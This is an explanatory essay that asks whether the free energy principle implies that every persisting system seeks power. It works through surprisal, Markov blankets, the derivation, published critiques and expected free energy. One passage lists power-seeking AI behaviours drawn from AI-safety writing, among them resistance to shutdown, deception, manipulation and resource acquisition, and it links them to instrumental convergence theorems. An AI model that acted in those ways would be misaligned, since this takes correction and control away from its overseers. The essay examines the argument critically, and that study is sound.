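# Does the free energy principle imply that all persisting systems seek power?

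## The free energy principle, power, and the argument that links them

The free energy principle is a mathematical account of what it takes for something to persist as a thing separate from its surroundings. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed it in the 2000s as a theory of the brain. Over about fifteen years, he and his collaborators extended it to cells, whole organisms and, in its most ambitious versions, anything with a boundary. Its central claim is that a system that stays distinct from its environment can be described as minimising variational free energy, a quantity that roughly measures how badly the system's internal state accounts for what happens at its boundary.

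*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) introduces the principle with the question "if things exist, what must they do?" Many theories in biology start instead from the question of what things must do in order to exist. One answer to Friston's question, which has circulated mostly among people who work on AI safety, is that they must seek power. The argument is that if staying in existence means avoiding surprise, and the surest way to avoid surprise is to control what happens next, then everything that lasts should be trying to gain control over its future. That would apply to a bacterium, a company and, on a literal reading, a pebble.

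### Surprisal, boundaries and free energy

The surprisal of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms, a certain event has a surprisal of zero, a coin landing heads 0.693, and a one-in-a-hundred event 4.605. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* (2025) gives the example of an elephant in an office, which is very improbable and so has very high surprisal. Even a stone can be in a state of high surprisal, because the term doesn't refer to a feeling. Surprisal depends on the probability distribution used. In the most general form of the free energy principle, this is the distribution of states in which the system is typically found, so being under water has low surprisal for a trout but high surprisal for a cat.

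A system has typical states only if that distribution stays the same for a while. When the probability of finding a system in each of its states no longer changes with time, the system is in a steady state. The system itself may still change constantly. A person's temperature rises and falls through the day, but the share of time it spends at each level is much the same from one month to the next. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) compares the steady-state distribution to a phenotype, a recognisable pattern that lasts. Organisms maintain theirs only by constantly taking in energy, which makes it a nonequilibrium steady state. Lifeless matter can also have one, such as the rolling cells that form in a layer of fluid over a hot plate and keep their pattern for as long as the heat flows.

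To define the inside and outside of a lasting pattern, Friston borrowed the Markov blanket from statistics, a term the computer scientist Judea Pearl coined in 1988. A system's Markov blanket is the set of states that, once known, make its inside and outside statistically independent, so that observing the outside reveals nothing more about the inside. Friston and colleagues split the blanket into sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry it outwards. In their account of a single cell, the surface membrane is sensory, the protein filaments beneath it are active, and the rest of the cell's contents are internal.

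So the outside affects the inside only through the blanket, and many different states of the world could produce the same blanket state. A generative model represents this situation as a joint probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes. It specifies how likely each cause is before any observation, and how likely each observation is given each cause.

Suppose someone hears a noise from the next room, caused by either the cat or the wind, which are equally likely beforehand. The cat would make this noise with probability 0.9 and the wind with probability 0.1. The overall probability of the noise is half of 0.9 plus half of 0.1, or 0.5, so its surprisal is 0.693. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives the correct belief after the noise as 0.9 for the cat and 0.1 for the wind.

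Two causes make for an easy sum. A brain or a robot faces far too many possible causes to add them all up, so it can compute neither the surprisal nor the correct belief directly. Variational free energy gets round the difficulty. Write *o* for the observation, *z* for its cause, *p* for the generative model and *q* for an approximate belief about the cause. Then the variational free energy is

F = E_q[ln q(z) − ln p(o, z)] = KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | o)) − ln p(o)

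where E_q means an average over causes, weighted by the belief *q*. The final term, −ln p(o), is the surprisal. The term before it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the approximate belief lies from the correct one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. Free energy can therefore never fall below surprisal, which is what it means to call it an upper bound. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains why this helps: the first expression for F needs only the belief and the joint distribution, and never the sum over every possible cause.

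For the noise in the next room, three beliefs give these values:

| Belief (cat, wind) | Distance from correct belief | Surprisal | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.693 | 1.204 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 1.758 | 0.693 | 2.451 |

A listener who hears the noise and stays undecided has a free energy of 1.204. Adopting the correct belief lowers it to 0.693. No belief can lower it further, because changing a belief doesn't change how improbable the noise was.

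Two terms here can mislead. A "belief" is only a probability distribution. A cell has one in the sense that its internal states vary with outside conditions and can therefore represent a distribution over them. Variational free energy is a different quantity from the free energy of physics, as Friston and colleagues make clear, although the formulas have a similar form.

### Action and planning

The listener could get below 0.693 only by changing what there is to hear. Active inference holds that perception reduces free energy by revising beliefs to fit the world, and that action reduces it by changing the world to fit those beliefs. It is also a method for building artificial agents. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of humans and AIs, gave an example in an interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. A person predicts that in a few seconds she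 will be holding a cup of tea, but her hand is empty. She can remove the error by revising her prediction or by picking up the cup.

If a system could always revise its expectations to match what it senses, it would never need to act, so some expectations must resist revision. Kulveit gives the example of body temperature. Evolution has fixed this expectation, so an animal that is cooling down cannot simply come to accept being cold. Without such fixed expectations, he said, an active inference system would by default just try to make its environment more predictable, while exploring a little.

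Models of active inference usually write such expectations down as a preference distribution, which gives the probability with which the agent assumes it should observe each outcome. Levine describes a creature that expects a body temperature of 37°C, finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. Suppose, for illustration, that its preference distribution gives "warm" a probability of 0.95 and "cold" 0.05. Feeling warm then has a surprisal of 0.051, and feeling cold 2.996. If going out leads to cold 80% of the time without a coat and 10% of the time with one, the average surprisal is 2.407 without the coat and 0.346 with it.

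That average is one part of expected free energy, the score that an active inference agent gives to a plan. The other part is a deduction for information. The more the agent would learn about the hidden state of the world from a plan's observations, the lower the score, and the agent favours low scores. If two plans have the same average, it will take the more informative one. Expected free energy scores a plan by observations the agent has not yet made, unlike variational free energy, which scores a belief about an observation that has already arrived.

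### What "power" can mean

The argument from persistence to power differs greatly depending on what a writer means by power. In the most modest sense, power is enough influence over one's circumstances to stay within viable bounds. A woodlouse that walks out of the sun has it. *Contextual perception under active inference* (2021) describes this sort of influence when it says that biological systems act to stay within the physical boundaries "that support their existence". Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, likewise writes of control sufficient for homeostasis, the upkeep of a stable internal condition. An animal that can reliably stay fed, damp and uninjured has no more power of this sort to gain.

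Power can also mean having many options open. A traveller at a railway junction has more of it than one at the end of a branch line, even if neither boards a train. Empowerment and POWER are two precise measures of this idea. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its later observations. If four buttons each reliably open a different door, empowerment is 1.386, the natural logarithm of four, but it is zero if they all open the same door. Kiefer notes that empowerment is high only when outcomes are both varied and controllable, so a large range of outcomes adds nothing if the agent cannot choose among them. POWER, a measure from Alexander Turner and colleagues, is how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals.

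People who talk about power-seeking machines usually fear another kind of power, which is growing control over other things and other agents. LessWrong's *Power Seeking (AI)* defines power seeking as attempting to gain "more general ability to control their environment". *Institutional AI* (2026) lists hacking, resource acquisition, resistance to shutdown, deception and manipulation as typical behaviours. Hallgren's *Power-Seeking = Minimising free energy* (2023) explicitly includes other agents in its chess example, where one player's power grows as the other player's moves matter less. Power in this sense has no built-in level at which an agent has enough.

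Someone can have one of the three without another. A prisoner in a warm cell with regular meals has what survival requires but almost no options. A usurper who is afraid to leave his palace may command millions of people but have very few options.

Saying that a system persists is also different from saying that it acts in order to persist, or that it acquires more control than persisting requires. A granite boulder persists without acting to do so. A bacterium acts to persist when it swims towards sugar, but the swimming doesn't show whether it also accumulates control beyond its needs. The forum essay *Instrumental Convergence Without Agency* makes a similar distinction. According to the essay, systems that maintain themselves need resources and repair as a matter of physics, but the claim that such a system will strategically seek resources or resist human control is of a different kind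 and needs a theory of agency.

### The argument in four links

With these terms in hand, one can set out the argument as a chain:

1. Whatever persists minimises surprisal.
2. Whatever minimises surprisal now also plans to minimise it later.
3. Planning to minimise later surprisal means gaining control.
4. Control gained in this way is power in the sense that the power-seeking theorems use.

Several writers have asserted versions of this connection. Hallgren equates power-seeking with minimising free energy, and Kiefer holds that active inference entails empowerment. *Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence* (2022) equates minimising expected free energy with the pursuit of generally useful means. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, maps the usual list of such means, including resource acquisition, onto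 an active inference model. All four claims are about agents, and they extend to all persisting systems when combined with link 1, which is about anything that lasts.

*Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) defends Link 1 forcefully, calling free energy minimisation "a physical necessity" for any system that persists as a distinguishable entity. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, make the claim for living things, which they say "are compelled to minimise their surprise" at any given time. The evidence on this link is mainly mathematical: the principle's derivation, its assumptions, and how many real systems meet them. Friston and colleagues compare the principle to the principle of least action in mechanics and say that, as mathematics, it is not falsifiable, though its postulates may or may not fit a given class of real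 things. This raises the philosophical question of how much such a principle can tell us about what boulders and bacteria will do.

Link 2 extends the argument from the present to the future. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl lowers its potential energy at every moment without any model of where it will end up, and a system might lower its surprisal in the same way. Planning, however, requires some way to compare future consequences. This link depends on the formal relation between variational and expected free energy, and on any grounds for distinguishing systems that plan from those that merely follow a path.

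Link 3 introduces control, and more kinds of evidence bear on it than on any other link. Researchers can compare expected free energy with empowerment term by term to see whether lowering the first must raise the second. They can also build simulated agents that minimise surprise and observe whether they control their surroundings, hide from them or stay still. Living systems also provide evidence, from neurons grown in a dish to organisms that have lasted a very long time while controlling very little. In each case, it matters which sense of power the evidence concerns, because an agent that secures its own survival has gained a kind of control.

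Link 4 connects the result to theorems about goal-directed agents, including Turner's. These theorems formalise instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as survival and resources, serve a wide range of final goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines the same thesis and concludes that it predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Testing link 4 largely means comparing definitions and assumptions. For the link to hold, the quantity that a surprise-minimising system increases would have to be the quantity in the theorems, and the system would have to be the kind of agent they describe.

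The conclusion covers all persisting systems, so one system that persists without seeking power would refute it. Whether a system counts as a counterexample depends on which sense of power is in dispute. A limpet that clings to its rock for years may show that persisting does not require growing control over others, but it still has all the influence it needs to stay alive. Refuting the universal claim would also not refute narrower ones, such as claims about agents that plan far ahead, which need their own evidence. The possible counterexamples also depend on link 1. If that link is true by definition, no persisting system can violate it, so a counterexample would have to break a later link, either by minimising surprisal without planning or by planning without gaining control.

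## The derivation: from persisting to minimising free energy

Link 1 of the argument, that whatever persists minimises surprisal, rests on a derivation from Friston's *Life as We Know It* (2013). *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019) rebuilt it at book length, and *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) dropped one of its main assumptions. All three versions begin with an equation of motion and end with a statement about beliefs. The opening steps are standard statistical physics. Most of the disputes concern the later steps, which deal with the boundary between a thing and its surroundings.

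### Motion, noise and a steady state

Each version starts from a Langevin equation, which splits the motion of a system into a regular part and a random part:

dx = f(x) dt + noise

Here x is the full state of a thing together with its surroundings. The function f, called the flow or drift, gives the direction and speed in which each state tends to change. The noise represents everything too small or too fast to track, and its strength, Γ, is half the variance it adds per unit of time. Da Costa (2023) defends this starting point in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, a doctoral thesis that Friston co-supervised, on the grounds that it agrees with the rest of physics. As particles grow larger and the noise shrinks, the equation reduces to classical mechanics.

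Nobody can predict a single noisy path, but the probability of finding the system at each point changes in a regular way. Drift carries probability along, and noise spreads it from crowded regions into empty ones. In the 2013 and 2019 versions, Friston assumes that the two effects eventually balance, leaving a steady-state density, p(x). This assumption is how the mathematics represents persistence. As Millidge and colleagues explain, the theory takes the steady state as an axiom and describes only how a system moves once it is in that state.

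### A particle in a bowl

The simplest case is a particle that can slide left or right in a bowl while the air jostles it. Let x be its distance from the bottom. Its drift is −x, so the slope pushes it back harder the further out it goes, and the noise has a strength of 0.5.

At the steady state, as much probability crosses any point leftwards as rightwards. Drift carries an amount f(x)p(x) across the point and noise carries −Γ dp/dx, so these two amounts must sum to zero. Dividing by p(x) gives

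f(x) = Γ d(ln p)/dx = −Γ dS/dx

where S(x) = −ln p(x) is the surprisal. The drift therefore points down the slope of the surprisal, and in one dimension that is the whole proof. For this bowl, the steady-state density is a bell curve with a variance of 0.5. Its surprisal is x² + 0.572, which has a slope of 2x, and multiplying that slope by −0.5 gives back the drift of −x.

| Distance from bottom | Surprisal | Slope of surprisal | Drift |
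|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.572 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.572 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 4.572 | 4 | −2 |

"Minimises" is a strong word for what happens here. The drift lowers surprisal at an average rate of 1 per unit of time, and the noise raises it at the same rate, so the particle's average surprisal stays at 1.072, above the minimum of 0.572 at the bottom of the bowl.

The particle also does nothing to cause this, because all the pushing comes from the slope of the bowl. It has no actions to choose between, so its empowerment is zero, and it cannot influence whether it stays in the bowl. It persists and moves towards states of lower surprisal without having power in any sense that matters to the argument.

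The formula fits a badly confined particle as exactly as a well confined one, so it has little to do with control. If rougher air raises the noise strength from 0.5 to 2 while the bowl stays the same, the particle wanders more widely, with a variance of 2, and its average surprisal rises to 1.766. Its surprisal is now x²/4 plus a constant, with a slope of x/2, and multiplying that slope by −2 gives −x, as before. The fit is exact in both cases because the surprisal is calculated from where the particle is usually found, which depends on the drift and the noise. If someone moved the bottom of the bowl five units to the right, the least surprising place would move with it.

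### Motion that leaves surprisal alone

With two or more dimensions, a system can be in a steady state and still keep moving in a consistent direction. Millidge and colleagues compare this to a cup of coffee into which the cream has fully mixed, while somebody goes on stirring. The proportions no longer change, but the liquid still goes round. The general formula therefore has two parts:

f = −Γ∇S + Q∇S

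The symbol ∇S is the slope of the surprisal in every direction. The term with Γ points towards lower surprisal. The matrix Q turns the slope through a right angle, so its term runs along contours of constant surprisal.

For example, a particle in a round bowl with a swirling draught might drift inwards at a speed of 1 and sideways at a speed of 3 when it is at a distance of 1 from the centre. Most of its motion then has no effect on its surprisal. Friston argues that this circulating motion comes to dominate as things get bigger, because noise averages out. Descent on surprisal describes the drift of a jittering speck fairly well, but only a small part of the motion of a planet, or perhaps an elephant.

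### From a boundary to a belief

Friston next divides the system into internal and external states, separated by a Markov blanket of sensory and active states. He assumes that external states do not directly influence active or internal states, and that internal states do not directly influence sensory or external states. If certain circulating terms also vanish, the flow of the active and internal states descends the surprisal of the thing's own states, which are its sensory, active and internal states.

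Action appears at this step, so it is the natural place to look for control. Friston splits the average surprisal of a thing's own states into the uncertainty that remains once the state of the surroundings is known and the mutual information between the thing and its surroundings, which measures how closely the two vary together. One way to lower the total is to weaken this coupling, and Friston describes active and internal states as appearing to minimise their statistical coupling with external states. A seed in its coat fits that description at least as well as an expanding empire does. But Friston adds that closer coupling also has a benefit, because it leaves less uncertainty once the surroundings are known. The formula alone therefore favours neither weaker nor stronger coupling.

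Next, the derivation pairs the most likely internal state for each state of the blanket with the distribution of external states for that same blanket state. Suppose that when an animal's skin is b degrees warmer than usual, its core is most likely 0.5b degrees warmer than usual and the weather 2b degrees warmer. A core that is one degree warmer than usual is then paired with weather that is most likely four degrees warmer. An observer could infer the weather from the core's temperature, and in this sense the core holds a "belief" about the weather.

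Such a pairing does not always exist. If the core warmed by the same amount whether the skin was a degree too hot or a degree too cold, one internal state would correspond to two opposite kinds of weather. Millidge and colleagues note that the pairing always exists in standard linear systems but is not guaranteed in general.

The final step is to define the system's belief as the correct one. Free energy exceeds surprisal only when a belief differs from the correct one, so under this definition the two are equal, and a system that descends surprisal also descends free energy. Millidge and colleagues admit that this may look like "a mathematical sleight of hand", but they think it shows that one can legitimately read the motion as inference. Either way, the definition adds no new force, so calling the temperature of an animal's core a belief does not change how the core behaves.

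The mathematics also treats the inside and the outside alike. Millidge and colleagues point out that if the core infers the weather, the weather also infers the core. This makes it awkward to equate descending free energy with seeking control, because the sea would then seek control over the fish as much as the fish does over the sea. In the 2022 paper, Friston and colleagues break the symmetry by adding the assumption that noise has averaged out within the thing but not in its surroundings.

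### The gap between influence and independence

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, checked each step of the 2013 argument and found that several do not follow from the ones before. They begin with the blanket, which Friston defined in 2013 by which states directly influence which others. Later papers defined it by which states are statistically independent of which others, given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues constructed some systems that satisfy only the first definition and others that satisfy only the second.

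A small example shows how the two can come apart. Let e be the temperature of the weather, b that of an animal's skin and i that of its core, all measured from their usual values. The weather acts on the skin and the skin acts on the core, but nothing acts in the other direction:

de = −e dt + noise

db = (e − b) dt + noise

di = (b − i) dt + noise

Each noise term has a strength of 0.5. The weather doesn't affect the core directly, but among animals with the same skin temperature, weather and core temperature are still correlated, at about −0.04, because the core lags behind the skin. Of two animals with equally warm skin, the one in hotter weather is more likely to have been warming up, so its skin was probably cooler a short while ago and its core hasn't caught up yet.

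The correlation is slight, but the statistical definition requires it to be zero. It would be zero if each influence were equally strong in both directions, because the system would then have no circulating flow. So the problem arises away from equilibrium, where living systems are. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) reports the same problem in two standard models of nonequilibrium systems.

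Biehl and colleagues also dispute the step from surprisal to free energy. They disprove, with a counterexample, Friston's 2013 assertion that there is always a suitable belief that depends only on internal states. Letting the belief depend on the blanket as well would rescue the claim but make it trivial, since one could then define the belief to be the correct one. They also find an error in the claim that the belief must end up correct. The 2013 argument shows at most that the distance between the belief and the correct belief has a slope of zero, which would also be true if the belief were wrong by a constant amount.

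In their reply, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) concede that neither definition of a blanket implies the other. They restrict the principle to systems that satisfy both, where the blanket arises because each state is influenced by only some of the others, and they acknowledge that the early papers left this condition out. They dismiss the counterexamples as systems of a different form from those they mean. They treat a belief that stays wrong as the ordinary difference between exact and approximate inference.

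This is a reasonable way to repair a theorem, but it changes link 1 from a claim about whatever persists to a claim about whatever persists and also meets both conditions. The repaired theorem does not apply to the animal in the weather, though that animal may persist as well as anything does. As Biehl and colleagues stress, the objections do not affect models that assume a free-energy-minimising agent from the outset. Such models do not depend on the claim that everything that persists is such an agent.

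### How many systems qualify?

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined this question for linear systems, in which the force on each state is a weighted sum of the states and exact solutions are available. They treat three requirements as independent: a division into sensing and acting, a statistical blanket, and strict limits on the circulating flow. The systems that met both the blanket and flow conditions were "extremely specialized". In general, they also lacked the asymmetric influence expected when sense organs take signals in and limbs carry effects out. Biehl and colleagues had similarly found that, under one set of assumptions from the later papers, sensory states stop having any direct effect on internal states, which makes it hard to see why they should be called sensory.

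Aguilera and his co-authors raise a separate problem about averages. In the repaired theory, the flow that descends free energy is an average over all the states compatible with a given state of the blanket, so it does not tell us what a particular organism will do next. If half of a crowd walks north and half walks south at the same speed, the average velocity is zero even though everyone is moving. Millidge and colleagues report that the average flow and the actual motion can diverge even in simple linear systems.

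Defenders of the principle reply that small, simple systems are the wrong place to look for blankets. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites work in which the probability of finding a blanket between subsets of a system's states approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. That work uses "soft blankets", which allow the inside and outside to remain slightly dependent on each other given the blanket. A "blanket index" measures this remaining dependence and equals zero for a perfect blanket. By this standard the animal's skin may well be good enough, since a correlation of −0.04 is small.

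The reply helps, but nobody has established how much of the derivation still holds when its conditions are met only approximately, a gap that Millidge and colleagues acknowledge. Also, if nearly every division of a large system has a Markov blanket, then having one does little to distinguish a thing that persists from an arbitrary group of the system's parts.

### Paths in place of states

A more thorough repair is to define the blanket over whole trajectories, which Da Costa says is now clearly the proper boundary. This closes the gap in the weather example. Someone who knows the full history of the animal's skin temperature can learn nothing more about its core from the weather, because that history already includes the delay that caused the leftover correlation. Da Costa also describes a "sparse coupling conjecture", under which a blanket over trajectories implies a blanket over states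 in systems that are sufficiently nonlinear and high-dimensional. The conjecture has only been partially demonstrated so far.

The path version also does not require a steady state. Friston and colleagues assign surprisal to a whole path, according to how far noise has pushed the system off the course it would have followed under drift alone. The least surprising path has no such deviations. For the particle in the bowl, released at a distance of 2, that path is 2e^(−t), which brings the particle to 0.736 after one unit of time.

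The same calculation works without a bowl. Reversing the sign of the drift puts the particle on a dome, where it rolls away ever faster. Its least surprising path is now 2e^t, which reaches 5.437 after one unit of time and grows without limit. This particle follows its path of least surprisal as closely as the confined one does. In the path version, low surprisal means only that a system follows its own drift, wherever that leads, and not that it is somewhere usual, as in the state version.

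This matters for the argument about power, which requires surprise to threaten a system's existence. The path version still involves a weak form of persistence, since a thing must keep its blanket, and the law of its motion must stay fixed, for as long as the description applies. But that period can be short, and keeping to a path does not by itself extend it.

For the step to beliefs, Friston and colleagues "conjecture" that each blanket history has a different most likely internal history. They support this by observing that almost all maps between such infinite-dimensional spaces of histories can be inverted, at least over part of their range. They then define the system's belief as the correct distribution of external histories, which makes free energy equal to surprisal by construction. The result would not cover a thing whose interior responds identically to two different blanket histories.

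### Things that change as they last

Other critics begin with biology. In *Laying Down a Forking Path* (2022), Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer defend enaction, the view that organisms make sense of the world through the activity that keeps them alive. They argue that living things are path-dependent, whereas a steady-state density gives the same probabilities whatever has happened before.

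The 2013 and 2019 derivations rely on a related assumption, ergodicity, which says that averages over one very long history match averages over all the states the system could be in. A particle in a bowl with two hollows satisfies this assumption. Given enough time, the particle crosses the ridge between the hollows, and its position no longer indicates where it started. By contrast, a child who grows up speaking Finnish will never have grown up speaking Portuguese, however much time passes. Di Paolo and his co-authors add that development can change a system's variables and laws, as well as which of a fixed set of states it is in.

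Millidge and colleagues accept that ergodicity, taken literally, fails for most self-organising systems. They suggest reading the principle as a local theory, valid over a limited region and a suitable stretch of time. The path version offers a similar answer, since it allows the laws of motion to change slowly while the states change quickly. This answer seems adequate for an animal slowly gaining weight, but it is less convincing for a tadpole growing legs, because the original equations have no variable for the position of a leg.

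The philosopher Kathryn Nave argues in *A Drive to Survive* (2025) that living things persist without invariant statistics. An organism lasts by continually rebuilding itself from new material, and it changes in the process, so it need not keep returning to a fixed set of states.

A butterfly illustrates the difficulty. Statistics gathered from the caterpillar would make flying extremely improbable. Statistics from the insect's whole life would make flying normal, but the insect goes through each stage only once, so its life is not a steady state. Statistics from one quiet afternoon may be steady enough, but they leave out how the insect survived from spring to summer. If Nave is right, link 1 fails for the systems whose persistence most needs explaining.

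A defender can answer with the path version and treat the insect's entire life cycle as its characteristic path. This requires considering many possible butterflies, since a probability over whole lives describes a population of lives. It also gives up the principle's original, more intuitive claim that an individual stays alive by keeping to its usual states.

The 2013 and 2019 derivations assume a steady state for the whole system, including the external states. Millidge and colleagues object that a person can keep a stable body temperature while flying across the world to a conference. The assumption leaves out the interesting question of how a body does this when its surroundings are not steady.

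### Where a system is found and what it brings about

The state version of the result therefore covers systems with fixed laws and simple noise that have reached a steady state together with their surroundings, and that have both kinds of blanket and a usable map from inside to outside. Millidge and colleagues list about twenty assumptions, and think it unlikely that a brain meets every one. Some simple physical systems qualify exactly, and a resting animal may qualify approximately for an hour or so. A growing child, a company that changes its business and a species that is still evolving all persist without qualifying, at least over the periods in which those changes matter. The path version covers many more systems, but only because it requires something weaker than persistence and supports weaker conclusions about what low surprisal achieves.

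Even where the result holds exactly, it doesn't explain what keeps the system where it is. Imagine two rooms that both stay close to 18 degrees, a cellar with thick walls and a room with a thermostat and a heater. If the temperature in both returns to 18 at the same rate and fluctuates by the same amount, the equation for the particle in the bowl describes both, with x as the distance from 18 degrees. The rooms then have the same steady-state density and the same surprisal, and both "minimise" surprisal equally well. But if the electricity fails in midwinter, the cellar stays as it was and the heated room goes cold. Only the heated room depended on something that sensed the temperature and acted on it, and nobody could have told that from the density alone.

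The theory's own proponents are cautious about this. Friston and colleagues ask whether minimising free energy explains internal dynamics or merely describes them. They answer that an observer who can see only the blanket can say no more than that it "looks as if" the inside is inferring the outside. Millidge and colleagues argue that one has to know how a system moves before working out which free energy it minimises, so the free energy cannot be used to predict the motion.

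An engineer building a machine can reverse the order, first writing down the density that the machine should settle into and then deriving the movements that will take it there. Friston and colleagues think this is where the theory becomes practically interesting. In such a machine, the stored density is one of the causes of its behaviour, and editing it would make the machine go somewhere else. An animal that carries a prediction of its own body temperature may work in a similar way. The particle in the bowl carries no such density or prediction, although the same formula describes its drift.

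## From present surprise to planning ahead

Link 2 of the argument is the claim that whatever minimises surprisal now also plans to minimise it later. Active inference scores plans by expected free energy, so the link holds only if this quantity can be derived from variational free energy.

### How expected free energy scores a plan

Write π for a plan, *o* for a future observation and *z* for its hidden cause. Let *q* be what the agent predicts under the plan, and p̃ its preference distribution. Expected free energy, G, then has two standard forms:

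G(π) = KL(q(o | π) ‖ p̃(o)) + E_q[H(o | z)]

G(π) = −E_q[ln p̃(o)] − E_q[KL(q(z | o, π) ‖ q(z | π))]

The first form is the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the distance between the observations the agent expects and the ones it prefers. Ambiguity measures how unpredictable the observation would be even to someone who knew its cause. It uses the entropy H, which is the average surprisal of a distribution.

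The second form is the average surprisal from the earlier coat example minus the information gain, which is how far the agent expects the observation to shift its belief about the cause.

Suppose someone minding an incubator thinks the eggs are equally likely to be warm or cold. She has two thermometers that can show only "warm" or "cold". The good one is always right, and the faulty one is right 60% of the time. Her preference distribution assigns probability 0.8 to a "warm" reading and 0.2 to a "cold" one.

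| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Average surprisal | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the good thermometer | 0.223 | 0 | 0.916 | 0.693 | 0.223 |
| Read the faulty thermometer | 0.223 | 0.673 | 0.916 | 0.020 | 0.896 |

Risk plus ambiguity equals average surprisal minus information gain. Reading a thermometer doesn't warm the eggs, and she expects each reading half the time whichever thermometer she picks, so the average surprisal is the same for both plans. The plan to read the good thermometer scores better only because that thermometer is more informative.

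### Two ways to extend free energy into the future

Parr and Friston, among others, have defended expected free energy by arguing that the alternative contradicts the free energy principle. According to the principle, everything about an organism changes in ways that minimise free energy, including whatever determines its plans. An organism that did not expect to minimise free energy in the future would choose plans that failed to do so, and it would therefore not be a free-energy-minimising system.

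Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object that this reasoning needs a definite notion of the free energy of a future event, and that there is more than one candidate. They look for a quantity with two properties of variational free energy: it should compare the belief formed after an observation with the generative model, and it should be an upper bound on surprisal. The quantity they arrive at, which they call the free energy of the future, has both:

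Free energy of the future = E_q[ln q(z | o) − ln p̃(o, z)]

Expected free energy = E_q[ln q(z | π) − ln p̃(o, z)]

The formulas differ only in that the upper one contains the belief the agent will hold after the observation, while the lower one contains the belief it holds beforehand. Subtracting the expected information gain from the upper formula gives the lower one.

They argue that an agent that minimised the free energy of the future would pursue its preferred outcomes while exploring as little as possible. That may be slightly too strong. They show in their appendix that when the agent's beliefs are exact, this quantity equals the average surprisal, which is 0.916 for both thermometers. Such an agent would have no reason either to avoid the good thermometer or to choose it, so any curiosity it had would have to come from something else.

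With exact beliefs, subtracting the information gain also makes expected free energy a lower bound on the average surprisal of a plan's outcomes, so lowering it need not lower that surprisal. For example, when the keeper switches from the faulty thermometer to the good one, she lowers her expected free energy from 0.896 to 0.223, but her readings are no less surprising on average.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley accept the common defence that exploring is a disadvantage at first but a benefit later. This is a good reason for an engineer to build a curious agent, and natural selection may have favoured curious animals for the same reason. But the defence is a claim about what works in a given environment, and it doesn't follow from the mathematics of free energy.

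They also propose a third quantity, the free energy of the expected future, which measures the distance between the future an agent predicts and the one it wants. It retains the information-gain term and becomes ordinary variational free energy once an observation arrives. They leave open which of these quantities, "if any", the free energy principle requires. Their analysis covers models with discrete time steps, and they allow that the continuous-time physics behind the principle might supply the missing connection.

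### Derivations from the physics

Friston took the physical route in his 2019 monograph, and Millidge and colleagues set it out in their mathematical walkthrough. The derivation compares two probability distributions over the states of a system that has not yet reached its steady state. One describes where the system is likely to be at some later moment, given where it started, and the other describes where it will typically be once it has settled. Expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprisal of the system's later states, and the gap between the two is the distance between these distributions. The gap closes as the system settles, so Millidge and colleagues conclude that settling can be interpreted as approximately minimising expected free energy.

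This upper bound is compatible with the lower bound in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* because the walkthrough measures surprisal against the distribution predicted for the later moment, whereas that paper measures it against the preference distribution.

The particle in the bowl also settles, though it has no plan. If it starts at a distance of 2 from the bottom, the gap between its predicted distribution and its steady state is 1.517 after half a unit of time, 0.546 after one unit and 0.073 after two. Its average surprisal can rise as it settles. If it starts at the bottom, the average rises from 0.572 to 1.072 as noise spreads out its predicted distribution.

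The path-integral paper by Friston and colleagues contains a tighter result for things so large that the noise in their own states has averaged out. For such a thing, the surprisal of the path taken by its active and internal states equals an expected free energy that includes information gain, so nobody has to subtract that term by hand. In the proof, the absence of noise means that what the thing senses determines what it does, while its actions and the state of the world together determine what it senses. This removes the uncertainty, so the terms that would otherwise separate the two quantities cancel.

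The same assumption rules out the situations in which a planner most needs to weigh ambiguity, such as reading a faulty thermometer, whose errors are sensory noise. Friston and colleagues call the ambiguity term "redundant" for describing these systems, and explain that applications keep it so that an agent will seek out unambiguous situations. They suggest that treating sensory noise as a fast-changing part of the surroundings could extend the result to noisier things. Even so, the result describes which paths are likely, and a thing can follow the most likely path without having compared it with any other.

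### Usual states and preferred states

"Surprise" also changes meaning between the present and the future. At a steady state, surprisal depends on where a system is usually found, but in a plan it depends on what the agent prefers. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two distributions in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* and criticise earlier work that equated them.

Someone who has been ill for two years is usually in pain and would prefer not to be. If she minimised surprisal relative to her usual states, she would stay ill. The distribution of usual states might match the distribution of preferred states for a system at its steady state, but Champion and colleagues point out that an active inference system is not always at steady state. Link 2 requires the two distributions to match, or at least an account of how the first gives rise to the second.

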